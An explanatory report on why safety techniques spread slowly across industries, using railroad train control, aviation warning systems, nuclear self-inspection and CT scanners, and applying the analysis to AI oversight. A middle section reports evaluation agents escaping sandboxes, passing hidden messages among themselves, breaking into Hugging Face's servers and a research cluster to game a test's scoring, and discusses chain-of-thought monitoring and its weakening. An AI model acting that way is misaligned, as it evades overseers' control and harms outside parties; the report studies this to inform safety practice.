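# What Triggers Delayed Adoption of Safety Techniques Across Industries

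## What delayed adoption is, and why working safety techniques wait

Delayed adoption is the gap between when a safety technique first works and when most of the people who could use it do. A safety technique is a device, procedure or method whose main purpose is to prevent or limit harm. American railroads finished installing positive train control in December 2020 (Federal Railroad Administration, 2020), about fifty years after accident investigators first recommended something like it. The system brakes a train automatically when its crew misses a stop signal or goes too fast. Pulse oximeters, which measure a patient's blood oxygen through a clip on the finger, spread through US operating rooms in about four years in the mid-1980s, according to Hannenberg (2021), in *Takuo Aoyagi, Ph.D., American Society of Anesthesiologists Honorary Member*.

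In this report, a driver is an event or condition that makes adopting a delayed safety technique profitable, compulsory or hard to refuse, such as a deadly crash, a new law or a cheaper version of the equipment. The waiting period runs from the technique's first workable version or first official recommendation to the driver that set off its spread. The response time runs from that driver to near-complete adoption, meaning about 90% of the relevant users or equipment, or to the date a law sets for full compliance, if there is one.

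### Where the clock starts

The measured length of a delay depends on the year in which the count begins, and most techniques have several reasonable starting years. Congress made train control compulsory in 2008, and the response time was twelve years, but the length of the waiting period before 2008 depends on the starting year. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018) goes back to 1906, when Congress asked for a study of automatic devices. Federal regulators first ordered such devices onto about 5,000 miles of track in 1922. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, made its first recommendation in 1970 and a much fuller one in 1997, when it asked for the technology on every line that carries passenger trains. Counted to 2008, the wait is 86 years from the 1922 order, 38 from the 1970 recommendation and 11 from the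 1997 one.

The NTSB (2021) counts from 1970 and dates its campaign at more than fifty years. In *Congratulations, NTSB!*, former railroad manager Schanoes objects that the 1970 text only asked the regulator to study whether some form of automatic control was feasible, and that the board closed the matter after the regulator replied in 1972 that the cost and scale of installation ruled it out. He says the first real system came about fifteen years later, when the Burlington Northern railroad ran one on parts of its network and then dropped it for reasons unrelated to reliability or safety. The delay is best given as a range, since it is 38 years counting from an official recommendation and a little over 20 counting from a workable version.

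The length of the oximeter's waiting period also depends on where the count starts. Hannenberg notes that the Mayo Clinic adapted an ear-worn ancestor for use in anaesthesia in 1949, that the Japanese engineer Takuo Aoyagi described the pulse method in 1974, and that a monitor practical enough for the operating room reached the market only about 1983. If the arrival of that monitor was the driver, the waiting period was nine years from Aoyagi's report and 34 years from the Mayo Clinic's version. "Fifty years against four" therefore compares the whole history of train control with only the last stage of the oximeter's. The response times differ less, at twelve years for train control and about five for the oximeter, and the two waiting periods overlap.

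Medical researchers have also struggled to measure delayed adoption. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers that tried to measure how long health research takes to reach patients, but few could be compared because they measured different things at different points in time. *How long does biomedical research take* cites three separate estimates of the lag between research and clinical practice. All three were 17 years, but each covered a different part of the process, so the matching figures do little to confirm one another.

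### Why prevention spreads slowly

New products tend to spread along an S-shaped curve. A few people try them, use climbs quickly, and growth levels off once nearly everyone has them. The climb is usually faster when the advantage is direct and easy to see, according to *Healthy Food as a New Technology*, which summarizes work by the communication scholar Everett Rogers. Safety techniques mostly lack that kind of advantage. In *Diffusion of preventive innovations* (2002), Rogers described preventive innovations, which people adopt at one time to avoid an unwanted condition later, and attributed their slow spread partly to the delay before any reward. *The diffusion of innovations perspective* (2010) gives the low-salt diet, the home burglar alarm and flood insurance as examples.

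The reward is also hard to see when it does come. Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen (2023), in *Recognizing the preventive quality in the adoption of innovations*, call the outcome of successful prevention a "non-event". When the railroads met their deadline, the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, promised that the board would "silently mark our success with every train crash prevented". A railroad knows what the equipment cost but cannot name the passengers it saved. Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen also cite research that found a similar bias among voters, who rewarded politicians for spending on disaster relief rather than on prevention.

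The same researchers' data seem to contradict the theory. They expected the preventive quality of solar power (it helps to avert climate change) to put Finnish households off, but among 284 usable answers to an online survey, it was the strongest contributor to people's intention to sign up. However, the respondents had chosen to answer a survey on an electricity company's website, they reported an intention rather than a purchase, and one of the contracts on offer had a basic fee of about €4 a month. Prevention can appeal to people when it is cheap and they care about the cause, but their situation is very different from that of a firm deciding whether to spend millions on preventing an accident it has never had.

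Invisible success cannot fully explain the delay, as two surgical techniques show. In the New Yorker essay *Slow Ideas*, the surgeon Atul Gawande (2013) compared ether with antisepsis. Surgeons first saw ether in a public demonstration in Boston in October 1846, and by the following June their colleagues in most regions of the world were using it. Joseph Lister published his method of killing germs with carbolic acid in 1867, and it took a generation to become routine. Gawande rejected money as an explanation, since a lower death rate should have attracted paying patients just as painless surgery did. He also rejected complexity, since surgeons put up with ether inhalers that needed constant tinkering. That left him with two differences. Pain was visible and immediate, unlike germs, and ether made surgeons' own work easier, whereas carbolic acid burned their hands.

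A single pair of cases cannot show how much each difference matters, but the oximeter helps to separate them. Like antisepsis, it succeeds when a harm does not happen, and the accidents it guards against were far rarer than the infections Lister fought. It still spread quickly. Cooper, who helped to found the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, thinks the critical factor was that it took the guesswork out of judging a patient's oxygen and left the anaesthetist less anxious, though he admits in *Aoyagi's Legacy in the US* (2021) that he has no data to prove it. The timing fits his explanation, because anaesthetists did not wait for evidence that the device saved lives. Hannenberg reports that as late as 2014 a Cochrane review, a systematic survey of medical trials, found no evidence that oximeters changed the outcome of anaesthesia. The benefit to the user seems to have driven adoption,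 which proof of safety often fails to do.

Most industrial safety techniques offer the user no such gain. The firm pays, and the people who benefit are mainly passengers, neighbours or patients. Competition makes this worse, because a firm that installs a technique before its rivals must either charge more or earn less. US railroad regulators made a similar argument in 1998, in a reply to the NTSB that the Congressional Research Service quotes. They warned that a burden on passenger railroads could lead to cuts in service and send travellers to less safe forms of transport. They added that a passenger railroad could not make its trains much safer by investing alone, since freight companies often owned the track and ran most of the traffic on it. Each railroad had a reason to wait for the others, because the first to invest would have paid the full cost and received only a fraction of the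 benefit.

### A rule for when a firm adopts

These reasons fit into one inequality. A firm adopts a safety technique when

c < s × Δp × L + b

The yearly cost of the technique is c, and Δp is the firm's estimate of how much the technique lowers the yearly probability of an accident. L is the total harm an accident would do to everyone, and s is the share of that harm the firm expects to pay for. The firm's other yearly gains from adopting, such as faster work or calmer staff, are b, which is negative when customers leave for a cheaper rival. Few managers write this calculation down, but it shows where a sensible decision for the firm can differ from a sensible one for everybody else.

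Suppose a technique costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. On average, it prevents $5 million of harm a year (0.5% of $1 billion), so society comes out $3 million ahead. Now suppose the firm expects to pay for only 20% of the harm and gains nothing else from the technique, so that b is zero. The firm would save only 20% of the $5 million, or $1 million a year, which is less than the technique costs, so it declines.

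Δp in this sum is the firm's own estimate, which can be far too low. Green argues in *Why Is Safety So Hard?* that people tend to treat very unlikely accidents as impossible, and that each uneventful day leads them to take a little less care. He cites a study of household accidents in which 74% of the injured people had not thought they were at risk. His examples are pedestrians and workers, and a large company with actuaries ought to estimate risk better. Still, a firm that has run for thirty years without a disaster can't tell from that record alone whether its yearly risk is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

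The drivers work by changing the terms. A mandate is a law or rule that requires a particular technique, or a result that only the technique can deliver. A champion is a person inside a firm or profession who pushes for a technique's adoption. An exclusion is a clause in an insurance policy stating that a kind of loss is not covered. The last column of the table gives the change that would be enough on its own to make the firm in the example adopt the technique.

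| Driver | Term it changes | Change needed in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic accident | Δp as the firm sees it, sometimes L | Δp rises from 0.5% to above 1% |
| Mandate | b, through the penalties the firm avoids; it also ends the advantage of rivals who hold back | Expected penalties above $1 million a year |
| Lawsuits | s | s rises from 20% to above 40% |
| Insurance | b, through lower premiums; s, through exclusions | Premium discount above $1 million a year |
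| Falling cost | c | c falls from $2 million to below $1 million |
| Champions | Δp as the firm sees it, sometimes b | Δp above 1%, or other gains above $1 million a year |

An accident changes Δp by changing the firm's estimate of its starting risk. If the technique halves the risk, and a disaster at a competitor convinces managers that their yearly chance of an accident is above 2%, not the 1% they had assumed, the same equipment becomes worth buying.

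Because s, Δp and L are multiplied together, two small changes can lead a firm to adopt when neither would be enough alone. Raising s from 20% to 30% brings the firm's saving to $1.5 million, which is still too little. Raising Δp from 0.5% to 0.75% instead has the same effect. Making both changes brings the saving to $2.25 million, and the firm adopts. If s is close to zero, this part of the sum stays too small to justify the technique, however frightening an accident is.

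Two conditions can keep s low. The first is insurance that covers the loss whatever the firm does. This creates moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care when someone else will pay. The second is a shortage of assets. A firm worth $100 million can pay at most a tenth of a $1 billion loss, whatever a court awards, so its s cannot exceed 10%. Such a firm is judgment-proof, meaning its assets are too small to pay for the harm it could cause, so liability deters it too little.

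A firm that declines can be making the right choice for society too. Had the technique in the example cost $6 million a year, it would have cost more than the harm it prevented, and waiting for a lower price would have made sense for everyone. The Federal Railroad Administration took this view of train control in 2004. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency estimated in an analysis for Congress that the costs exceeded the direct safety benefits, and it expected the technology to become more affordable. So a long wait does not by itself prove neglect. Delay is troubling when the cost falls between the firm's saving and society's, which in the example means between $1 million and $5 million a year.

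Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face a similar calculation. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Researchers there and elsewhere work on scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check unaided. In one such method, a second AI system reads the first one's output, such as a long computer program, and lists possible faults, so a person only has to judge whether each one is real. The worry is that developers will research these methods, publish the results and never use them. The rule gives some grounds for this worry, because extra computing and slower releases add to c, much of the harm from a badly supervised system would fall on outsiders, and serious accidents are still too few for anyone to estimate Δp with confidence. A developer that slows down may also lose customers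 to one that does not. However, a second system that finds bugs makes the product better as well as safer, much as the oximeter made the anaesthetist's work easier. A method that guards only against rare misbehaviour has no such benefit, so developers are more likely to delay adopting it.

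## Catastrophic accidents

A catastrophic accident changes how likely managers, officials and the public think another one is, and for a while it makes doing nothing hard to defend, although safety techniques cost the same as before. The accident leads to adoption only if people notice it, investigators or specialists identify a technique that would have prevented it, and a regulator, a legislature or the firms themselves act before attention moves on.

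In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon treated problems, proposals and politics as separate streams. Specialists work on their proposals for years, whether or not anyone in power is interested. A crash or a scandal can then push a problem to the top of the agenda and open what Kingdon called a policy window, a short period in which someone with a finished proposal can attach it to the problem. The window closes when officials feel they have dealt with the problem or when another crisis displaces it, so a proposal that still needs three years of engineering is usually not ready in time.

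Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, asked in *After Disaster* (1997) which events open such windows. He defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or suggests greater harm to come, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and officials at almost the same time. The last condition matters because it leaves an industry no time to prepare its explanation before the public learns of the problem. Birkland also found that a disaster's effect on policy depended on who was ready to use it. Earthquakes changed policy more than hurricanes did because seismologists and engineers were already pressing for earthquake preparation, while no comparable group was pressing for hurricane preparation.

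Governments do not always make substantial reforms after a catastrophe. *Policy Shock* (Balleisen et al., 2017) contains ten case studies of how rich democracies responded to crises in offshore oil, nuclear power and finance. Some responses were cosmetic and hid inaction, while others strengthened incentives, forced firms to disclose more, reorganized government agencies or tightened technical standards. In *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (2014), written during that project, Balleisen listed factors he thought made significant change more likely. These were severe harm with obvious villains and victims, a persuasive story about the cause, a run of similar events, a perception that the crisis bears on one's own situation, and earlier government work on reforms that opponents had blocked. He added that the process often takes a decade or more.

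Balleisen was unsure about one recent case, the explosion of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which killed 11 workers in April 2010. The US government quickly broke up the agency that had both collected oil revenue and policed safety. But it did not finish a rule on blowout preventers, the valves that should have sealed the well, until 2016, and it loosened that rule in 2019. This delay is roughly what Kingdon's account would predict for a measure that was not ready when the policy window opened.

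The ten cases cannot show how often accidents lead to reform, because the editors picked crises that some regulatory change had followed. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) acknowledge this in *Recalibrating risk*, the book's closing chapter. They suggest that Hurricane Katrina and mass shootings in the United States may have changed little, and point to the federal Acid Rain Program of 1990 as a major reform that no crisis preceded. The better test is to follow particular techniques through particular accidents.

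### Ground proximity warning: a rule within a month

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727 on its way to Washington's Dulles airport, flew into a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. A controller had cleared the crew for the approach while they were still more than 40 miles out, and they took this as permission to descend at once to an altitude that was safe only nearer the airport. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for passing the warning to other airlines.

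A ground proximity warning system guards against this error. It measures the aircraft's height with a radio altimeter, which bounces a signal off the ground, and works out how fast the gap is closing. An alarm sounds in the cockpit if the aircraft is sinking too quickly for its height, or is close to the ground without its landing gear down. By the end of December 1974, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had issued a rule requiring the system on large turbine-powered airliners. Airlines had to comply by 1 December 1975, exactly a year after the crash, though those that could not meet the date could ask for an extension.

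Most of the work behind the FAA's final rule was already done before the crash of Flight 514, though the rule took less than a month to issue. Donald Bateman, an engineer at a company that later became part of Sundstrand, had developed a working device by the end of the 1960s, and some airlines had begun to fit it voluntarily. The NTSB had asked the FAA to consider such devices in its 1972 report on a crash at Huntington, West Virginia, that killed 75 people. The speed of the rule also suggests preparation, since US agencies normally publish a draft and take comments before issuing a final rule, which tends to take months. The FAA acted before the official cause was known, as the NTSB finished its report on Flight 514 only in late November 1975, days before the compliance date.

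The crash therefore mostly affected the timing of the rule. The FAA might well have required the same device a year or two later without it, which would make the accident's contribution small. The waiting period, counted from the 1972 recommendation, was under three years, and the response time was about one year. Because adoption was fast, early units gave so many false alarms that some pilots ignored them or switched them off, and manufacturers spent the following years making the units more selective.

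### Collision avoidance: three accidents and an act of Congress

Devices to keep aircraft from colliding took much longer, despite accidents. On 30 June 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. The public outcry helped to produce better radar coverage and, in 1958, the new federal agency that became the FAA, but it did not lead to a collision avoidance device because nobody had one that worked.

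Engineers did have the central idea. John Morrell of the Bendix company had proposed in the 1950s that an alarm should depend on the time left before a collision, and not on distance. The time is easy to estimate:

time to collision = distance ÷ closing speed

Two jets 10 miles apart and closing at 1,200 miles an hour would collide in 30 seconds. A light aircraft drifting towards another at 100 miles an hour from the same distance has six minutes, so an alarm at that point would only be a nuisance.

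The collision-avoidance designs of the 1960s and early 1970s failed partly because of false alarms in crowded airspace and partly because of economics. They worked only between aircraft that carried the same special equipment, so an airline that bought the device before everyone else got almost no protection from it, and Δp in the adoption rule was close to zero for the first buyers. In the mid-1970s engineers designed a device that used the transponders most aircraft already carried, which are radio units that answer signals from air traffic control radar. The device sent its own signals and listened for the replies, so it protected its owner against any aircraft with a transponder, even if the other aircraft did not carry the new device.

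This design was still under development at the time of the next major collision, on 25 September 1978, when a Pacific Southwest Airlines jet hit a small Cessna over San Diego. The crash killed 144 people, seven of them on the ground. In 1981 the FAA chose a version called the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), and prototypes flew on Piedmont airliners soon afterwards, but the FAA still did not require airlines to install it.

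The third collision happened on 31 August 1986, when an Aeroméxico DC-9 and a small Piper struck each other over Cerritos, a suburb of Los Angeles, killing 82 people. This time a design for a collision-avoidance system existed, and the FAA had been working on it for five years. Congress, impatient with the delay, passed a law in December 1987 requiring the system on airliners with more than 30 seats by the end of 1991. Manufacturers and airlines could not meet that deadline, so in 1989 Congress extended it to the end of 1993. The response took about seven years from the accident and six from the law.

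TCAS was a less complete remedy for the accident than the law implied. The Piper's transponder did not report its altitude, so TCAS could have warned the airline crew that another aircraft was near but could not have told them whether to climb or descend. The FAA had to address this separately by requiring altitude-reporting transponders near busy airports. A focusing event helps whichever proposal is most advanced, which may not fully address the accident itself.

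### Nuclear operators: an industry that inspects itself

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Misled by their instruments, the operators cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the reactor's core melted. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, and operators there had also reduced the water before they understood the problem. The operators at Three Mile Island were never told what had been learned from that incident. As with the United crew's warning near Dulles, no one was responsible for passing it on.

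A presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, reported in October 1979 and urged the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards. Utilities had already begun to plan for this, and in December, nine months after the accident, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Every US company with a nuclear plant joined. The institute collects and circulates reports of faults and near misses. It also regularly sends teams, partly drawn from other utilities, to inspect and grade each plant. It does not publish the grades, but chief executives hear how their plants compare, and a poor grade can embarrass them.

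The title of Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), gives the usual explanation of why rivals agreed to this. After Three Mile Island, executives believed that one more serious accident, at any plant, could turn the public and the regulator against all of them. Each firm's losses now depended on its competitors' care as well as its own. Unlike the railroads, which each had a reason to wait for the others to install train control, nuclear utilities had a reason to join together, and because they all joined at once, none carried the cost alone. It also helped that utilities hardly competed, since they sold power in separate regions, mostly at regulated prices.

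Peer pressure seems to have worked best when backed by a regulator with the power to close a plant. The institute criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute's harsh verdict helped push out the utility's top executives only after the shutdown order.

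### CT scanners: when buyers change their minds

In October 2009 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reported that 206 patients at Cedars-Sinai hospital in Los Angeles had received about eight times the intended dose of radiation during CT scans of the brain. More cases followed at other hospitals, and the press covered the story heavily. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021), by the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, uses the scare to test whether a change in how people see a risk is enough to change what firms develop.

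Galasso and Luo compared patents on imaging equipment that uses radiation with patents in other medical technologies, before and after the news broke. If the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, any extra growth in the radiation group measures the effect of the scare. Patents on ways to reduce radiation risk rose relative to the comparison group, and so did the number of new radiation devices that the FDA cleared for sale. They attribute this to demand, as hospitals and patients began to care about dose and low-dose scanners became easier to sell. In the adoption rule, this raises b, the firm's other gains, without a new mandate on manufacturers or a change in their liability.

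The result is the best statistical evidence in this report that an accident can lead to the adoption of safety techniques through market pressure alone, though it measures invention and new products more directly than use in hospitals. There was also some legal pressure, since California ordered hospitals in 2010 to record the dose of every CT scan. Buyers of the product studied could compare doses, whereas an airline passenger in 1974 had no practical way to choose an aircraft with a ground proximity warning.

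### When accidents are not enough

Accidents are not always enough to make an industry adopt a safety technique. American railroads had many collisions that train control would have prevented before they installed it. Aviation allows closer comparisons, because the same regulator dealt with accidents that differed in a few respects. The table adds two techniques to those already described. In February 1988 a fire broke out in the cargo hold of an American Airlines jet as it approached Nashville, and everyone survived. In May 1996 a hold fire brought down ValuJet Flight 592 in the Florida Everglades and killed 110 people. Two months later TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island with 230 people aboard, and investigators eventually traced the explosion to vapour in a fuel tank. Inerting prevents such explosions by filling the empty part of the tank with low-oxygen gas.

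| Accident | Technique | Device ready? | Cause soon clear? | Officials already asking for it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Canyon, 1956 | Collision avoidance | No | Yes | No | New agency and radar, no device |
| Dulles, 1974 | Ground proximity warning | Yes | Yes | Yes, since 1972 | Rule within a month |
| San Diego, 1978 | Collision avoidance | No, in development | Yes | In part, through FAA research | Design chosen in 1981, no requirement |
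| Cerritos, 1986 | Collision avoidance | Nearly | Yes | Yes, through an FAA programme | Law after 16 months |
| Nashville, 1988 | Fire detection and suppression in cargo holds | Yes | Yes | Only after the fire | FAA declined on grounds of cost |
| Everglades, 1996 | The same | Yes | Yes | Yes, since 1988 | Rule in under two years |
| Long Island, 1996 | Fuel-tank inerting | Not at a practical weight and cost | No | No | Rule after 12 years |

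How soon a mandate followed an accident depended mostly on whether the equipment was ready. The three mandates that came within two years were all for equipment that was ready or nearly ready. The slowest was for fuel-tank inerting, which became practical for airliners only after FAA engineers showed in the early 2000s that a simple, light system was enough. Mandates also tended to come faster when officials had already recommended the device, but this factor is hard to separate from readiness because officials seldom recommend a device that nobody can build.

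The cause was clear in most of the cases in the table, so they show little about what happens when it is unclear, as it was with the Boeing 737. After a 737 crashed at Colorado Springs in 1991, the NTSB closed its first investigation without finding a cause. A second 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, and the board did not attribute that crash to a fault in the rudder control until 1999. Nobody could press for a remedy until the fault was known, and the FAA ordered a redesigned control in 2002.

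The cargo fires of 1988 and 1996 involved much the same device, cause and hazard, yet regulators refused to require the device after the first and required it after the second. A standing recommendation explains some of the difference, but the 110 deaths in 1996 probably explain more. Regulators who weigh costs against benefits count the lives a device would have saved, so a fire that everyone survives adds little to the case for requiring it, even if they survived only by luck. Seven accidents from one country and one industry can't show how much each factor matters, but they are evidence that a disaster isn't always enough to bring about adoption, and they suggest that near misses are especially weak triggers.

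### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its AI models could hack, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent, a copy of a model that carries out a long task on its own, had to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI meant to keep each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access and no way to contact the other agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents exploited weaknesses in shared software to reach the internet and leave messages for one another, and then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI had not planned to release, and it ran with fewer safeguards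 than OpenAI's products.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Two of the researchers were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one was from the safety group Redwood Research. Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They had already found a shortcut to the right answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring system to check how they had got them. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. The agents gained nothing by it, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they got their answers.

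The investigation was independent within limits that OpenAI set. The researchers spent six days on its premises and had about 1,300 transcripts. Because the transcripts were so numerous and long, they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information, although the researchers state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not review OpenAI's planned fixes. The NTSB, by contrast, can compel evidence and publishes its own safety recommendations.

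OpenAI already had the missing safety technique, chain-of-thought monitoring, in which one AI system reads the step-by-step reasoning that another writes as it works and alerts people to suspicious passages. It is a form of scalable oversight, because people could never read 70,000 messages fast enough. OpenAI reports that before July it had been monitoring many of its large training runs and most internal use of its coding agents. But it had not turned the monitors on for this evaluation. When the company later tested its current monitor on records of the incident, it concluded that the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had by then improved its monitors with knowledge of the incident.

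There had been warnings too. The first stray message between agents was sent on 12 May, and in late May one of OpenAI's teams saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed a shared service. Security staff rebuilt the service, wiping the message board without understanding what it was, and let the evaluations resume. The agents had a new board by 8 July. As at Davis-Besse, people inside the system had seen the problem, but those who could have stopped it did not know what the others had seen.

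### What OpenAI changed, and how much the incident caused

OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in on 21 July. The changes that followed may have been responses to the break-in or to the company's conclusion on 7 August that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. Astra had no part in the break-in. The table groups the main changes by the cause that best fits the timing and OpenAI's own account in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026).

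| Change | Timing | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Halt to research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Immediately after the incident | The incident |
| Two-week pause in some training of models meant for release | By 18 August | Both |
| Monitoring of all training runs and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | By 18 August | Mainly the incident |
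| Monitoring of every use of Astra with tools | After 7 August | Astra |
| A new test built from ExploitGym's hardest tasks | By 1 September | The incident |

OpenAI's new monitoring uses detectors that need little computing power to check a model's internal activity at every step, and passes anything suspicious to more thorough AI investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. That is a large amount of computing power that the firm could otherwise use for research, which may explain why it earlier monitored only the work it thought riskiest.

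OpenAI's representatives gave different accounts of the motive. Fortune (2026) reported that spokespeople told journalists on 18 August that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In the same briefing, OpenAI's Mia Glaese said everything the company was doing was "intended to prevent something like Hugging Face from happening again", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*, which cited CNN. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the journalist Alex Heath another reason: unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning behaviour their developers did not intend. The thezvi newsletter judged that this was perhaps the main reason, followed by the break-in and the models' growing abilities.

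Some of the response would have come without the break-in. OpenAI's policy already committed it to pausing development when a model reached the Critical level, and the company had been reacting to smaller failures. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, describes how the company suspended access to a model built for long tasks after the model showed unwanted behaviour that earlier tests had missed. The break-in most clearly affected which activities were monitored. OpenAI had not monitored internal evaluations because they seemed low-risk, but within a month it made monitoring compulsory for them. As with ground proximity warning, the technique was ready, and the accident determined when and how widely the firm would use it.

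OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August. On the new test, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. This shows that OpenAI trained against the failure it had just seen, and the company accepts that future incidents may look different. By the end of September, agents had again reached the public internet when they should not have, and OpenAI had again paused training of its newest models, according to an MIT Technology Review account relayed by *Media Monitor* (2026). The company's research chief, Mark Chen, said that it now monitored all training runs and had moved 5% to 10% of its computing power out of training. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported that METR then tested the monitoring, in an exercise published in October,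 and found that it still covered internal agents only in part. METR had not checked OpenAI's repairs. By 18 November OpenAI said that it monitored all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). If that is right, this one company took about four months to respond.

### Whether warning incidents will change other developers

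There is a case for optimism because monitoring already existed, the cause of the break-in was clear within weeks, and a developer can switch on software across its systems far faster than an airline can rewire a fleet. After OpenAI's disclosure, attention also spread to its competitor Anthropic, which reported evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). METR had already documented dozens of episodes of misbehaviour across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and more incidents seem likely. Balleisen thought that repeated events strengthen the pressure for reform and give people time to refine their proposals.

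There are also reasons to expect less. Nobody died at Hugging Face, and near misses have a poor record of prompting change. The Nashville fire, the United crew's close call and the valve at Davis-Besse each came before a similar disaster, and none was enough to prevent it. OpenAI calls the break-in a "warning shot", but the company had missed smaller warnings for two months. *Ajeya Cotra* (Patel, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview with one of the METR investigators, is subtitled "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get." If so, developers will have to act on evidence that would rarely have persuaded an aviation regulator to act.

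Cost also discourages monitoring. A rival that skips it saves something like the 20% that OpenAI now spends, and its customers cannot see the difference as hospitals could with a scanner's dose. AI developers are also less clearly harmed by each other's accidents than nuclear utilities were. California sued only OpenAI over the incident, and a competitor may gain customers from another firm's embarrassment. METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers study the causes of the worst, and *Policy Shock* recommends standing investigative agencies for much the same purpose. Such an agency could put a safety recommendation on file before a major accident, as had happened before Flight 514 crashed in 1974. For now, each company largely decides what outsiders may examine.

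A safety technique may also become less effective after firms adopt it. Ground proximity warnings that worked in 1976 kept working because the terrain did not change. Chain-of-thought monitoring, however, depends on models writing down their reasoning in a form another system can follow. In its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a substantial drop in how well monitors could follow that reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. A developer could therefore monitor everything its agents do and still be less likely to catch the next break-in than it would have been in July.

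## Laws and regulatory deadlines

A firm that would gladly install a safety technique may still refuse to be the only one paying for it. After the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI decided how much monitoring to pay for, and its competitors remained free to pay for less. Accident investigators and campaigners can change a firm's view of its own risk, but they can't change what its rivals do. A mandate applies to the whole industry from the same day, so no firm has to pay for the technique alone.

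The firm in the earlier example would pay $2 million a year for a technique that saves it $1 million. Suppose that adopting alone would also cost it $500,000 a year in business lost to cheaper rivals, leaving it $1.5 million short. A law that binds every competitor removes the $500,000 loss, because customers no longer have a cheaper firm to go to. The expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by managers' estimate of the chance of having to pay it, has to cover the remaining $1 million.

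A mandate sets a deadline for adopting safety equipment. Without one, a firm can gain by waiting for the equipment to get cheaper or for other firms to discover its faults. But a deadline works only if firms expect it to be enforced. Suppose a firm would install the equipment to avoid a yearly fine of $1.5 million, but not to avoid one of $750,000. If its managers see an even chance that lawmakers will postpone the deadline, the expected fine is only $750,000, and the firm waits. When most of an industry does the same, few firms are ready in time, and lawmakers must either punish nearly every firm or postpone the deadline.

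### Rules for finished and unfinished techniques

Some mandates codify a technique, making compulsory something that firms can already buy and some already use, as the 1974 rule on ground proximity warnings did. These mandates mostly speed up purchases. Other mandates force a technique by setting a deadline for something that nobody has yet made to work at the scale the law requires. Such a deadline is partly a guess about how long development will take. The 1987 law on collision avoidance came closer to this type, and Congress had to move its deadline.

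In 1893 Congress required American railroads to use couplers that lock automatically when two cars meet, and in 2008 it required positive train control. Both laws described a result and let the railroads choose the equipment. Railroads could order couplers that met the requirement in 1893, but in 2008 they could not order a train control system that did.

### Train control: Darien to Chatsworth

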